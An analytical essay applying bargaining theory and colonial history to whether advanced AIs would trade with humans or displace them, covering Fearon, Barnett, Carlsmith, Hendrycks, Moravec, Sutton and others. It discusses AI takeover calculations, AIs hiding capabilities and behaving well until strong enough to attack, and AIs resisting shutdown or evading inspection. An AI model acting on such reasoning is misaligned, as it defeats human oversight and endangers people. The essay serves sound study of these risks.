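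A peaceful settlement may be terrible for the weaker side. Suppose the stronger group, A, would win a war with a probability of 0.95, and each side's losses from fighting would equal 0.1 of the value of what is in dispute. The weaker group, B, would then rather surrender everything than fight. A settlement could leave B with no land to live on, even without direct violence. But if surrender meant starvation, B would have little to lose by fighting, because the losses from war would be small compared with what was at stake.

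The argument assumes that the two sides can divide what they are disputing and that neither likes taking risks. Fearon thinks most disputes meet these conditions, since states can usually add money or other issues to a deal. He finds two better explanations of why rational opponents sometimes fight.

One reason groups fight instead of reaching a deal is that a side has private information it has reason to hide or distort. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders refused to compromise because they thought Japan was too weak to attack. Japan had better intelligence about the Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. It could not correct the mistake by claiming to be strong, because the Russians would not have believed it, and revealing its plans would have made the plans less likely to work. The Aztecs similarly did not know who the Spaniards were,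 how their weapons worked or how many more might follow.

The other explanation is a *commitment problem*. A bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later be able to gain by breaking it. Fearon illustrates one version with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. With no sheriff to protect them, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings do not help as they might between shopkeepers, because the first betrayal kills the victim.

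*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions for war, such as commitment problems and private information, are necessary but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

### When the balance of power is about to change

The commitment problem most relevant to species and populations replacing one another arises when one side is growing stronger. In a simple example, an older group and a newcomer share a territory for eleven periods, and holding all of it for one period is worth 1. They can divide it as they like or fight. If they fight, each side loses 1 and the winner holds the whole territory from then on. The older group would have a 0.6 probability of winning in the first period, but only 0.1 from the second period onwards.

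If the older group fights today, it can expect:

0.6 × 11 − 1 = 5.6

If the older group keeps the peace, it can get at most 1 in the first period, by holding the whole territory. The newcomer could then start a war over the ten remaining periods and expect 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. The newcomer will not settle for less than 8, which leaves at most 2 for the older group. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 2 = 3 to the older group, so it attacks.

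War today is worth 5.6 to the older group and 3.4 to the newcomer, a total of 9. Without war they could share 11, and a split of 6.5 to 4.5 would leave both better off. But the older group could collect at most 1 of its 6.5 before the balance of power shifted, and after that the newcomer would do better to fight than to hand over the rest.

The size and speed of the change make a large difference:

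| Older group's chance of winning | Value of fighting today | Most that peace could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.6 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| Falls at once to 0.4 | 5.6 | 6 |
| Falls at once to 0.1 | 5.6 | 3 |
| Falls to 0.1 in ten equal steps | 5.6 | 7.5 |

If the older group's chance of winning suddenly falls below 0.36, no peaceful bargain can satisfy it. If the chance falls to 0.1 over ten periods, there is plenty of room for a bargain, because the older group never loses much bargaining power at once. This is one reason a fast shift in power is more dangerous than a slow one. The last column shows only what is possible. If the newcomer drove the hardest bargain it could in every later period, peace in the last row would be worth 5.5 to the older group, slightly less than war.

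In this example the declining side attacks because, as Fearon explains, it fears the peace it will have to accept once the newcomer is stronger. It may not expect the newcomer to attack. Fearon thinks this fear of a worse peace helped make German leaders willing to risk war in 1914, when Russia's army was growing. Such an attack does not require hatred or misunderstanding, since both sides in the model know each other's aims and strength perfectly.

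A related problem arises when what a weaker side could give up is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they believed he would use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union went to war with them.

Fearon adds that the rising side may gain by limiting its new strength or giving some of it away, if that removes the other side's reason to attack. In the era of balance-of-power politics, a European state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some as compensation.

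### Treaties and battles in North America

Settlers and Native Americans made treaties as well as war, so their history can help test when a stronger group conquers and when it trades. The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney studied how the two sides chose between war and treaties (*Raid or Trade?*, 1994). The International Center for Law & Economics' summary of their findings, also titled *Raid or Trade?*, reports that treaties were frequent and battles rare from the founding of the United States until about 1830. Warfare became the main way of settling disputes as the frontier moved west. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* dates the change slightly later, with treaties far outnumbering battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840 and battles outnumbering treaties over the next three decades.

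Anderson and McChesney explain the change by how much each side would lose by fighting compared with negotiating. As The American Conservative describes their model, disputes are more likely to turn violent if one side acquires better weapons, because that side then loses less by fighting. Negotiation is more likely if a tribe has clear land rights that other tribes recognize, since a buyer then knows whom to pay.

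The standing army may have been especially important. Before the Mexican War of the 1840s, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. After the government created a standing army during that war, settlers could pass much of the cost and danger to others. A book review from the Independent Institute gives a less flattering version of Anderson's explanation, in which wars became more common after the Civil War because a standing army needed someone to fight.

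This fits the history better than the simplest form of bargaining theory does. In Fearon's formula, smaller losses from fighting narrow the range of bargains that both sides would prefer to war, though some bargains remain as long as war causes any loss. The settlers would therefore have had no reason to prefer war to a treaty on very favourable terms. But Fearon deliberately treats each side as a single decision-maker that bears the losses from its own wars. If settlers gain the land while soldiers and taxpayers bear the losses, the people pressing for war have much less reason to look for a bargain.

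The timing remains weak evidence for the army's role. Settler numbers, railways and weapons were all changing in the same decades, and a simple count treats a skirmish and a massacre as one battle each. Bargaining theory predicts that Native nations, as declining powers, would have attacked early, while they were relatively strong, but the early decades had few battles. Some leaders saw the danger, such as the Shawnee chief Tecumseh, who organized a confederacy against further sales of land. But it was hard to foresee how many settlers would come, and many separate nations would have had to act together.

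Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concluded that the government used its military strength to lower the price it paid for Indian land. We would expect this from the bargaining range, because a seller is less able to refuse a stronger buyer. A treaty therefore doesn't prove that the exchange was fair, and a count of treaties overstates how much of the land changed hands by free consent.

The Acadians, French settlers around the Bay of Fundy in what is now eastern Canada, were an exception to the general trend. They lived in unusual peace with their Mi'kmaw neighbours for more than a century, until British forces deported most of the Acadians in 1755.

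The British treated the Māori of New Zealand very differently from Aboriginal Australians, and *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* suggests why. The Māori had guns, built sophisticated fortifications and sometimes held off larger British forces, so the British could see how much they stood to lose in a full-scale war. The Māori also had rulers the British could negotiate with, and they were more valuable as trading partners. Australia's small, mobile groups had fewer of these advantages, and the British treated their land as belonging to nobody. Opinion in Britain had also changed by the time of the Treaty of Waitangi, partly because the treatment of Aboriginal Australians had become a scandal. The comparison therefore supports bargaining theory but doesn't isolate the effect of military strength.

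### Would AIs trade with humans?

Barnett is one of the main defenders of the view that AIs would trade. He points out that an AI might do what people want because it shares their values, or because it gets something it wants in return, as an employee does. If such an exchange were stable, humans would not need to solve the harder problem of giving AIs exactly human values.

His example is an AI that cares only about making paperclips. If it could own property and sell its labour, it could work for humans and spend its wages on paperclips. More capable AIs would earn higher wages. Humans would start with most of the world's capital, and they could live on income from that capital and on government benefits even if nobody needed their work.

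Barnett gives several reasons why AIs would keep to this arrangement:

- An attempt to take over might fail, and the AIs that took part could lose everything. Each ally they recruited would make discovery more likely.
- War wastes resources that both sides could use.
- AIs would depend on the rule of law in their dealings with one another. If they stole from humans, they would weaken it.
- Today's AIs will become obsolete as better ones appear. They have reason to oppose a rule that lets the strong rob the weak, because they will be weak themselves one day.

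He also argues that if differences in values and power were enough to cause violent takeovers, we would see many more of them. Most people have somewhat different values from everyone else, and the rest of the world could easily overpower any one person.

One objection is that Europeans in the New World often took land by force, even though they could buy large areas of it for small amounts of manufactured goods. Language differences may have made trade harder for them than it would be for AIs, which already speak human languages. But these differences cannot be the whole explanation, since treaties became rarer in the United States as settlers and Native Americans got to know each other better.

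Colonial settlers had courts, contracts and secure property among themselves while they took the property of people whom their law did not protect. AIs could likewise respect one another's rights and leave humans out. In his argument about the rule of law, Barnett expects AIs to see a threat to human property as a threat to their own, but that depends on whether they regard humans as part of the same legal community. AIs' fear of becoming obsolete themselves is a better safeguard, though they might protect their own older models without protecting humans.

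Another objection is that Barnett's reasons would also have applied to the Neanderthals. Fighting them brought losses and risks, and no single modern human controlled all the others, yet the Neanderthals disappeared. Barnett accepts that a less capable population sometimes dies out through competition or violence. But he denies that this happens by default whenever the more intelligent group has different values, and he doubts that Neanderthals were less intelligent. Nobody knows how much of their disappearance was due to violence, so it is weak evidence against him.

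Barnett would not be very troubled if AIs peacefully acquired nearly all the world's wealth. He considers this far better than a violent takeover, and he imagines the AIs as conscious beings whose lives could be as full as ours. A critic can agree that violence would be worse and still ask what humans would live on with so little of the wealth.

### What an AI would gain by fighting

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a rational AI would try to take over the world only if it could make and carry out plans, and cared about results far enough in the future for a takeover to be useful. An AI whose only goal is to fetch coffee in the next five minutes would gain nothing from a takeover that takes a year.

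It would also need to prefer the attempt to its best peaceful alternative. The simplest way to write this is:

q × S + (1 − q) × F > B

Here *q* is the probability of success, *S* is how good success would be by the AI's own standards, *F* is how good failure would be, and *B* is the value of the best peaceful alternative. If the AI objects to lying or killing, any plan that requires them is worth less to it, which lowers *S* and *F*. Rearranging shows how confident the AI would have to be:

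q > (B − F)/(S − F)

| Situation, with success worth 100 | Failure (F) | Peaceful alternative (B) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI gets little from peace | 0 | 20 | More than 20% |
| It gets little from peace, but failure is very costly | −100 | 20 | More than 60% |
| It gets most of what it wants from peace | 0 | 90 | More than 90% |
| It gets most of what it wants, and failure is very costly | −100 | 90 | More than 95% |

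The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI takeover relies so heavily on the premise that some AIs will be able to take over very easily, in many different ways and with almost certain success. If *q* is close to 1, even an AI that is nearly satisfied has a reason to try, since total control would be slightly better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described an AI that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to make sure it has. If success is much less certain, the AI has to weigh takeover against its other options, and people can influence how much those options are worth to it.

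AIs with limited power might therefore behave well for reasons that would later disappear. Suppose an AI's attack would have a 30 per cent chance of success this year and a 99 per cent chance in five years. A patient AI in the third row would trade honestly for five years and then attack. Its good behaviour during those years would not show what it would do later. This is the commitment problem again, because the AI would benefit if humans believed a promise not to use its future strength, but it may have no way to make that promise believable.

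In that bargain, humans are the declining side. As in the eleven-period example, they might have a reason to shut the AI down while they still could, even if it had done nothing wrong. An AI that expected this would have a reason to hide its capabilities, and that private information would add to the danger. Fearon's remedy would be for the AI, or the company that built it, to accept limits on its growth that humans could verify.

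### Ants, bees and wages

People who doubt that AIs would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants* (2023), the AI researcher Katja Grace says she thinks the usual explanation for this is mostly wrong. That explanation is that humans are so much more powerful that ants have nothing to offer, or that humans could take whatever ants did have.

Ants could do things that humans value, such as cleaning or repairing places too small for human hands, or staying out of kitchens in return for sugar. Humans can't take these services by force, since killing the ants would not get the cleaning done. Grace argues that humans don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate well enough to agree on a deal. Humans and AIs can already communicate well enough to do this.

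Critics reply that ants could not plan a cleaning job, remember a promise or be held to it, even if someone translated the offer. A much faster and more intelligent AI might see similar limitations in humans. It could also decide that hiring humans was not worth the risk if one worker in a hundred might sabotage the machines.

Humans also benefit from animals without bargaining with them. Beekeepers breed bees for the traits they want, move the hives where they please, and take the honey. The bees get food and shelter but have no say in the terms. An AI that found humans useful might manage them in the same way. Grace's argument shows that a large difference in power doesn't necessarily rule out trade, but it doesn't show that the stronger side would choose trade over ownership.

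Economists argue that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, because of *comparative advantage*. If an AI is 1,000 times as good as a human at research but only twice as good at gardening, it can gain by doing research and paying a human to garden. This shows that trading with humans could be better for an AI than ignoring them, but the AI might also be able to take what humans own.

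Suppose a field feeds a gardener whose work is worth 10 a year to an AI. If the gardener accepts a wage of 8, both gain. But if the AI could earn 1,000 a year by covering the field with solar panels, the land would be worth far more to it than the gardener's work, which would be a poor reason to leave the field alone.

The AI could still get the land by trade. The field's owner could charge up to 1,000 a year in rent and become rich, while a gardener with no land would get nothing. Barnett's prediction that humans would live on capital is therefore more plausible than a prediction that they would live on wages. However, the AI could save nearly 1,000 a year by seizing the field instead of renting it. As human property becomes more valuable, an AI could gain more by taking it, so human safety depends more on whether anyone would stop the AI.

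### Legal rights for AIs

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed giving AIs some legal rights to protect humans. They argue that without such rights, humans and AIs with different goals would each have reason to attack first. Humans could switch an AI off or change its goals at any time, so it would have little to lose by resisting. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs. Both an AI and the humans who dealt with it could then gain more by trading over many years than by fighting once.

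In Carlsmith's terms, these rights would raise the value of the AI's peaceful alternative. An AI that moved from the first row of the table to the third would need more than a 90 per cent chance of success before it attacked, instead of 20 per cent. Rights might also make failure worse for the AI, since it could lose its property.

Fearon's gunslinger example suggests a limit to the proposal. The prospect of future trade discourages cheating if the cheated partner survives and can stop trading with the cheat. It discourages an attack much less if the first strike would eliminate the other side. Rights would therefore work best while neither humans nor AIs could win with a single attack.

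Human courts could enforce contracts against AIs only while humans, or AIs loyal to them, had the power to do so. Property that an AI accumulated during that time could make it stronger, just as the islands Stalin demanded from Finland would have strengthened his position against it. A law that at first gave AIs a reason to cooperate could therefore help them become strong enough that they no longer needed to.

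## Gradual routes to a post-human successor

Humanity could give way to a successor even if no AI ever attacks anyone. People might turn themselves into something else, or become unable to afford to live alongside machines. Competition might favour AIs that do not care about people, or people might let machines run their institutions until they can no longer take back control. Some writers who describe these routes welcome them, and others warn against them. None of the routes begins with violence, but each could come to involve force or deprivation.

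### Becoming the successor

The inventor Ray Kurzweil told Joy in 1998 that humans would become robots or fuse with them. The idea disturbed Joy, and he later discussed it with his friend Danny Hillis, co-founder of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines. Joy recalls Hillis replying that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis had already said elsewhere that "if I can be 200 with a body of silicon, I'll take it."

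Hillis was probably right that people would get used to gradual changes. Someone could get a pacemaker, then an artificial retina, then a memory implant, each as a separate medical decision, without ever having to decide whether humanity should end. But people also get used to things that harm them, so their lack of alarm would not show that the changes were good. Joy worried that a series of small, individually sensible advances could add up to great power and great danger.

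Moravec described an extreme version in *Mind Children* (1988). A robot surgeon measures a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that does the same job. The patient presses a button to switch between the program and the living tissue. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. Once the skull is empty, the program can move into a robot body. People could also be uploaded after living out their natural lives. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on programs that learn by trial and error, suggested in July 2026 that humans might one day rebuild their minds digitally after death (China Daily, *图灵奖获得者萨顿：AI如何理解死亡*, 2026).

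Moravec also thought of machines that had never been human as humanity's children. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, he said that robots "won't mean our extinction any more than a new generation of children" means the extinction of their parents. He expected people to adopt the machines by choice, first buying a robot that cleans the house, then one that learns, then one that claims to be conscious, and finally one that can explain why its owner's plans are a mistake.

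Comparing robot successors to children is misleading because parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, while humanity as a whole does not age. It could keep producing new humans for as long as they had food and somewhere to live. Even if people were fond of them, robots built in a factory would be newcomers among an existing human population.

Even if everyone could choose freely, some people would probably refuse to convert. If births balanced deaths among biological humans and 2 per cent of those remaining converted each year, half would have converted after about 34 years and 99 per cent after about 228. With a starting population of 8 billion, the last 1 per cent would be 80 million people. The process would stay peaceful only if the converted majority left the remaining biological humans enough land and food, and if nobody had to convert to earn a living.

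In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) warned that a human who became an expandable robot could be seriously dangerous. If governments banned conversion, some people would do it secretly, and he expected "very ugly confrontations" when others found out. Without restrictions, transformed humans might trample the planet deliberately or by accident. His compromise was to let people improve their bodies within broad human limits, but to make anyone who wanted more give up their legal status as a human and leave Earth, with enough money to set up a home in space. Enforcing this rule could require force. He also thought that beings in space who failed to keep up with their neighbours would probably be "eaten" and their materials put to other uses, and he expected this fate to be common among humans who waited too long before leaving.

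### Pricing humans out

In *Robot*, Moravec describes how humans could disappear without changing themselves or meeting any hostility. Together with his 1993 essay, the argument runs as follows:

1. Robots do almost every job more cheaply than people, so most people lose their wages.
2. Robot companies compete with one another for matter, energy and space.
3. Their bidding raises the price of these things beyond what humans can pay.
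4. Humans can no longer afford the necessities of life and die out.

Moravec says the companies would drive up prices "incidentally" as they tried to beat one another, without anyone needing to want humans gone. In the 1993 essay he also predicted that the prices of basic products would plummet, because robots would make them cheaply and people would have little money to buy them. Both predictions could be right for different goods. Factory-made clothes could become almost free while food became expensive, because growing food takes land and robots might have more profitable uses for it.

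AIs that use energy efficiently could make this problem either smaller or larger. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton left Keen Technologies in July 2026 to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses nearly 100 watts. One such AI would need little energy, but the energy in one person's food could run almost five of them. If each could earn as much as a person, their owners could easily outbid that person for energy.

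Whether people can stay alive depends on more than their wages:

wages + income from property + public payments ≥ cost of necessities

The following yearly amounts are invented:

| Situation | Wages | Property income | Public payments | Necessities | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker before automation | 30,000 | 0 | 0 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| The same worker after wages fall | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 15,000 | −10,000 |
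| Owner of shares in robot companies, after prices double | 0 | 60,000 | 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Person living on taxes from robot companies, after prices double | 0 | 0 | 35,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 |

Working horses had only the first kind of income, and their owners collected it. The US Department of Agriculture counted about 26 million horses and mules on American farms in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Tractors and trucks replaced them by lowering the value of their work, not by competing with them for oats. The economic historian Gregory Clark has pointed out that horses could always have stayed in work at some wage, but that wage became too low to pay for their feed. The same could happen to people even if AIs always had some reason to hire them.

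The number of farm horses and mules fell by just under 5 per cent a year on average. If a horse lives for about 20 years, roughly one in 20 dies each year in a stable herd, so owners could have caused nearly all of the decline by no longer breeding them. In practice they also sent many to slaughter, but we can't tell from the totals how many horses died early.

Horses are an imperfect guide to what would happen to humans, because they owned no property, could not vote to slow their replacement by tractors, and had owners who decided whether they bred. Humans could survive without wages if they kept enough property or political power. The comparison is most worrying for people who have neither, such as a worker with no savings in a country whose government ignores its citizens. It is also partly hopeful, since millions of American horses are alive today, mostly because people enjoy riding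 and keeping them, though their survival depends on their owners' goodwill.

Moravec thought that taxes could prevent the outcome he described. He wrote in *Robot* that markets are not completely free, and that governments could use taxes to support humans in comfort on what robots produce, "perhaps for a long while." His 1993 essay proposes a pension funded by taxes on robot companies, with governments gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. He also discusses a proposal by the engineer James Albus to give every citizen shares in trusts that own automated industries.

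Moravec's own argument about prices affects how heavy the taxes would have to be. Suppose that 8 billion people each need 10,000 a year for necessities, 80 trillion in total, and that robots produce 800 trillion a year. A 10 per cent tax would be enough. But if competition among robot companies made necessities five times as expensive, and the value of output stayed the same, the tax would have to be 50 per cent. Moravec also expected companies to leave communities that taxed them too heavily, which would limit how much any one community could collect. If that amount were too low to cover necessities, people would go hungry even if every company paid its taxes.

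His solution also relies on force. He calls taxation coercion, and he expected voters to punish disobedient robot companies, if necessary with force bought from other robot companies. Like the lawfully bought farmland, the arrangement looks peaceful while everyone obeys. He offered Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as examples of how well people can live when oil money and foreign workers do what robots would do. But Iraq had occupied Kuwait in 1990, and Kuwait had to depend on foreign armies to drive it out, as would any rich population that can't defend itself.

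### Selection among AIs

Moravec's tax depends on AIs that obey the law. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour AIs that don't. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection:

- **Variation:** individuals differ in their characteristics.
- **Retention:** later versions tend to resemble earlier ones.
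- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

None of these conditions requires genes, and Hendrycks thinks AIs will meet all three. He expects companies and armies to want AIs for different purposes. He also expects developers to base new AIs on old ones, or at least reuse their data and designs, and to copy whatever succeeds. He compares this to the history of web browsers. Google Chrome won users by adding features they wanted, and Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with a browser based on the same technology as Chrome.

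Hendrycks then argues that selection tends to favour selfish traits. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long among lions. For AI, he gives the example of two rival companies, one that tells its system not to get caught breaking the law and one that tells its system never to break it. The two systems may nearly always act alike, but the first has more options, so it should earn more and attract more imitators. A system that persuades people not to switch it off will also tend to last longer than one that doesn't.

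The argument is weaker where it moves from "selfish" to "harmful". Hendrycks defines selfishness by what a system does, regardless of intent, and says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, much as a tractor that replaces a horse would be. Selection plausibly favours systems whose spread leaves someone worse off, since successful products take customers from others. It is harder to show that these systems will also deceive people, seek power or have no motive to cooperate with humans, as Hendrycks fears.

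A developer could object that people decide which AIs to copy, as farmers decide which animals to breed, and that centuries of such choices turned wolves into dogs that are mostly gentle with children. Hendrycks replies that companies and governments choose under pressure from rivals. If a careful company turns down a profitable design, a less careful one may use it and take its customers. Buyers also can't select for traits they can't observe, so an AI that only appears useful may spread just as well as one that is useful.

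Even good inspection may not stop rule-breaking designs from spreading. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 designs secretly break rules, and that this makes them perform better than all the others. Inspectors catch 90 of the 100, and companies then copy the ten best designs that remain, all of which break the rules. If inspectors catch 99, one of the ten copied designs breaks the rules, the same 10 per cent share as at the start. The example assumes that breaking the rules always improves performance and that nobody learns from the designs that inspectors catch. If it improves performance only occasionally, or if developers can find and remove the cause of the rule-breaking, designs that follow the rules could spread instead.

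Selection among AIs could also be much faster than among animals. Hendrycks imagines many generations passing within minutes. The table uses the earlier formula, in which a design takes 9.2/s generations to go from 1 to 99 per cent of all AIs.

| Time between generations | Advantage s = 0.01 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 230 years | 23 years | 4.6 years |
| One day | 2.5 years | 3 months | 18 days |
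| One minute | 15 hours | 1.5 hours | 18 minutes |

But selection can work only as fast as success becomes visible. That may take seconds for a program that trades shares, but several quarters for one that manages a company. The first row is therefore more realistic than the last for AIs that do the most important work, unless simulations can reliably predict their performance. Slow tests would give regulators time to intervene.

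This process doesn't require AIs to attack anyone, but armies will also select AIs, and may do so for skill at fighting. Civilian AIs that spread without regard for people could deprive them of resources they need. Hendrycks accepts that coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent this kind of selection by stopping the competition.

### Handing over control

The Kurzweil book that alarmed Joy includes a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, on how humans could lose power without anyone seizing it. In his scenario, society becomes more complicated, machines make better decisions than people, and people let them make more. Eventually nobody understands the decisions that keep society running, and turning off the machines "would amount to suicide." Joy was appalled to learn that Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people, had written the passage, but he found merit in its reasoning.

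In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they can't function without them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. If AIs take over these roles, people will keep their formal rights for a while, but institutions will have less reason to respond to them. Losing influence in one area can also cause people to lose it in another. A company with few human workers can use its profits to lobby for laws that help it replace more of them.

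Humans could gradually lose influence without any AI disobeying them. Each manager, minister or voter may hand over a task because an AI does it better, and anyone who refuses may fall behind. Kulveit and his co-authors think people could lose their influence permanently and might eventually lose the resources they need to live. Even if people kept those resources at first, they would be unable to resist a later replacement.

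Moravec's plan for taxing robots would make this problem worse in one respect. Political scientists have long debated whether governments funded by oil have less need to listen to their citizens, since they don't depend on them for taxes. A government funded by taxes on robot companies would likewise depend less on taxing its citizens. Moravec also expected those companies to build detailed models of human psychology and use subtle cues to steer people, "like adults redirecting toddlers," including the voters who were supposed to keep the companies under control.

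Critics doubt that people would lose influence without noticing or resisting. If AIs faithfully served their users, anyone could ask one to monitor the government, vote their shares and warn them when they were losing influence. Modern states also support many people who produce little, such as the very old and the severely disabled, so usefulness can't be the only reason institutions look after people.

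A common version of this criticism holds that the state will fix the economy, or that voters will fix the state. Kulveit calls this a shell game, because it moves the problem to another institution that AI is also changing. His reply works against anyone who assumes that one institution will stay healthy while all the others change, but it does not show that they must all fail together. The care that states give to the old and the disabled is still evidence against the simplest form of the theory, but it comes from societies in which most adults work and vote, and many have elderly parents. There is no evidence yet from a society in which hardly anyone's work matters.

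This route could turn violent when people try to take back control. If machines run farms, hospitals and power stations, switching them off could leave many people without food, medical care or electricity, and those people may fight anyone who wants to do it. Rulers could also become harder to remove, because automated soldiers might carry out orders that human soldiers would refuse. In 1917 soldiers in Petrograd mutinied after their commanders had ordered them to fire on crowds, and the tsar abdicated within days.

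Even if humans kept control, only a few of them might hold it. Kaczynski imagined an elite that no longer needed anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might exterminate the rest of humanity, while a more humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until only the elite remained. The second outcome could be bloodless, but people would have fewer children because of manipulation rather than their own wishes.

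### Sutton's case for inevitable succession

Sutton thinks that humans will give way to a successor by one route or another, and that people should welcome it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, he gave a four-part argument:

1. No government or organization dominates the world, and there is no consensus about how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
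3. They won't stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AIs, or to AI-enhanced humans, is inevitable. But the four steps of his argument can each be likely without making the conclusion certain. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, all four would have a 66 per cent chance of being true. Sutton is unsure about the timing. Jin (2026), in *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来*, reports that Sutton gives a 10 per cent chance that people will understand intelligence deeply by 2030, and a 50 per cent chance that they will by 2040.

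The fourth step is the least secure. Sutton told Patel that most people have no influence over who controls atomic bombs or governments. Many of them are surely more intelligent than some leaders, so intelligence doesn't reliably bring power among humans. A large enough difference in intelligence might still bring power, as it has for humans over other apes.

Sutton's first premise depends partly on what people choose, and he has a clear preference. In *The future of AI*, a February 2026 talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, he urged people to avoid centralized control based on fear and to seek "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals in ways that benefit them all. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, a report on an earlier talk, lists what he opposes, including calls to pause AI,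 to limit its computing power and to align it with people's goals. If enough governments adopted such measures together, his first premise could become false, so he has to argue against policies that might prevent an outcome he considers inevitable.

Sutton also opposes central control for reasons other than inevitability. He worries that powerful central authorities would become authoritarian, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), and he considers cooperation the source of everything good in the world. He accepts that AIs, like people, will not cooperate if they grow up where cooperation is irrational, so he wants to change the world in which they learn. In IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, he similarly warns that treating AIs as adversaries could produce systems that resist us. These are reasons to avoid needless hostility, but they leave open what to do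 if an AI can gain more by taking people's property than by cooperating with them. Sutton himself admits that humans often "suck" at cooperation.

Supporters of peaceful succession sometimes appeal to history. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 event where Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that there are "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That may be true of human populations, but only because nobody has shown that the groups who exterminated others were smarter. It is false of species, since hunters wiped out Steller's sea cow, a relative of the manatee, within about 30 years of Europeans discovering it in 1741.

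Patel accepted all four of Sutton's steps but did not share his optimism, because succession could take many forms. The Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution both brought change, he said, but a Russian tired of the tsar would have wanted to know which kind to expect. Calling AIs our offspring doesn't settle whether they would be good successors, since the Nazis were human and nobody would want to hand the future to them. Everyone dies eventually, but it still matters whether someone dies in bed at 90 or is murdered at 30. Sutton's four steps could all be true whether AIs inherited the world from contented people who had chosen small families, bought it while people starved, or took it by force.

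Sutton partly agrees. He told Patel that there could be good and bad outcomes, and that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people." That condition would rule out much of what the conflict argument predicts, but someone would have to protect the people who refused to upload, sell their land or hand over their vote. Local courts and governments could do this without a world authority, as long as they were strong enough to enforce their decisions against the most intelligent systems. According to Sutton's fourth step, however, that strength would eventually pass to the systems themselves.

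## How machine successors differ from rival populations

In the historical cases, every newcomer was a population of living things that the residents had not made. Machines would differ in both respects, so those cases may not tell us anything about them. Writers who think the cases do apply often rely on one of two short arguments.

### Gorillas and second species

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls his version the *gorilla problem*, which is whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. In a passage from *Human Compatible* (2019), which Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* reproduces, he writes that about ten million years ago the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have essentially no future beyond what humans allow them.

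The passage doesn't explain why the machines would use their power against us. Humans harmed gorillas to get farmland, timber and meat, but a machine might have no use for these. Russell suggests a reason in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), where he imagines a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch.

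Gorillas are endangered, but humans have not replaced them in the sense used here, because gorillas still live in African forests. They have no say in whether those forests survive, so the gorilla problem is mainly about losing control. Most of the people who cut down the trees were not hostile to gorillas.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls his version the *second species argument*. According to Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, humans control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. AIs will eventually be better at these things. "If they don't want to obey us", humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. The short version doesn't say why they wouldn't want to obey, so Ngo's full report defends four claims:

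1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with ours.
4. They would gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo is most confident in the first claim, then the fourth, then the third, and least confident in the second, in each case assuming that the earlier claims are true. He accepts that he may have relied too much on treating AIs like people, and notes that human success depended on a relentless drive to survive as well as on intelligence. Past replacements can't help us judge the claim he doubts most, which concerns whether AIs will have goals, because every past newcomer, including the first farmers in Denmark, already wanted food, safety and offspring.

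The link between intelligence and power is also open to question. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them. It also suggests that humans may owe their position more to culture, which lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned, than to individual intelligence. This is a good objection to treating intelligence as a single quantity that decides every contest. But it is less reassuring about AIs, because they learn from a huge store of human writing and can pass on what they learn by copying a file.

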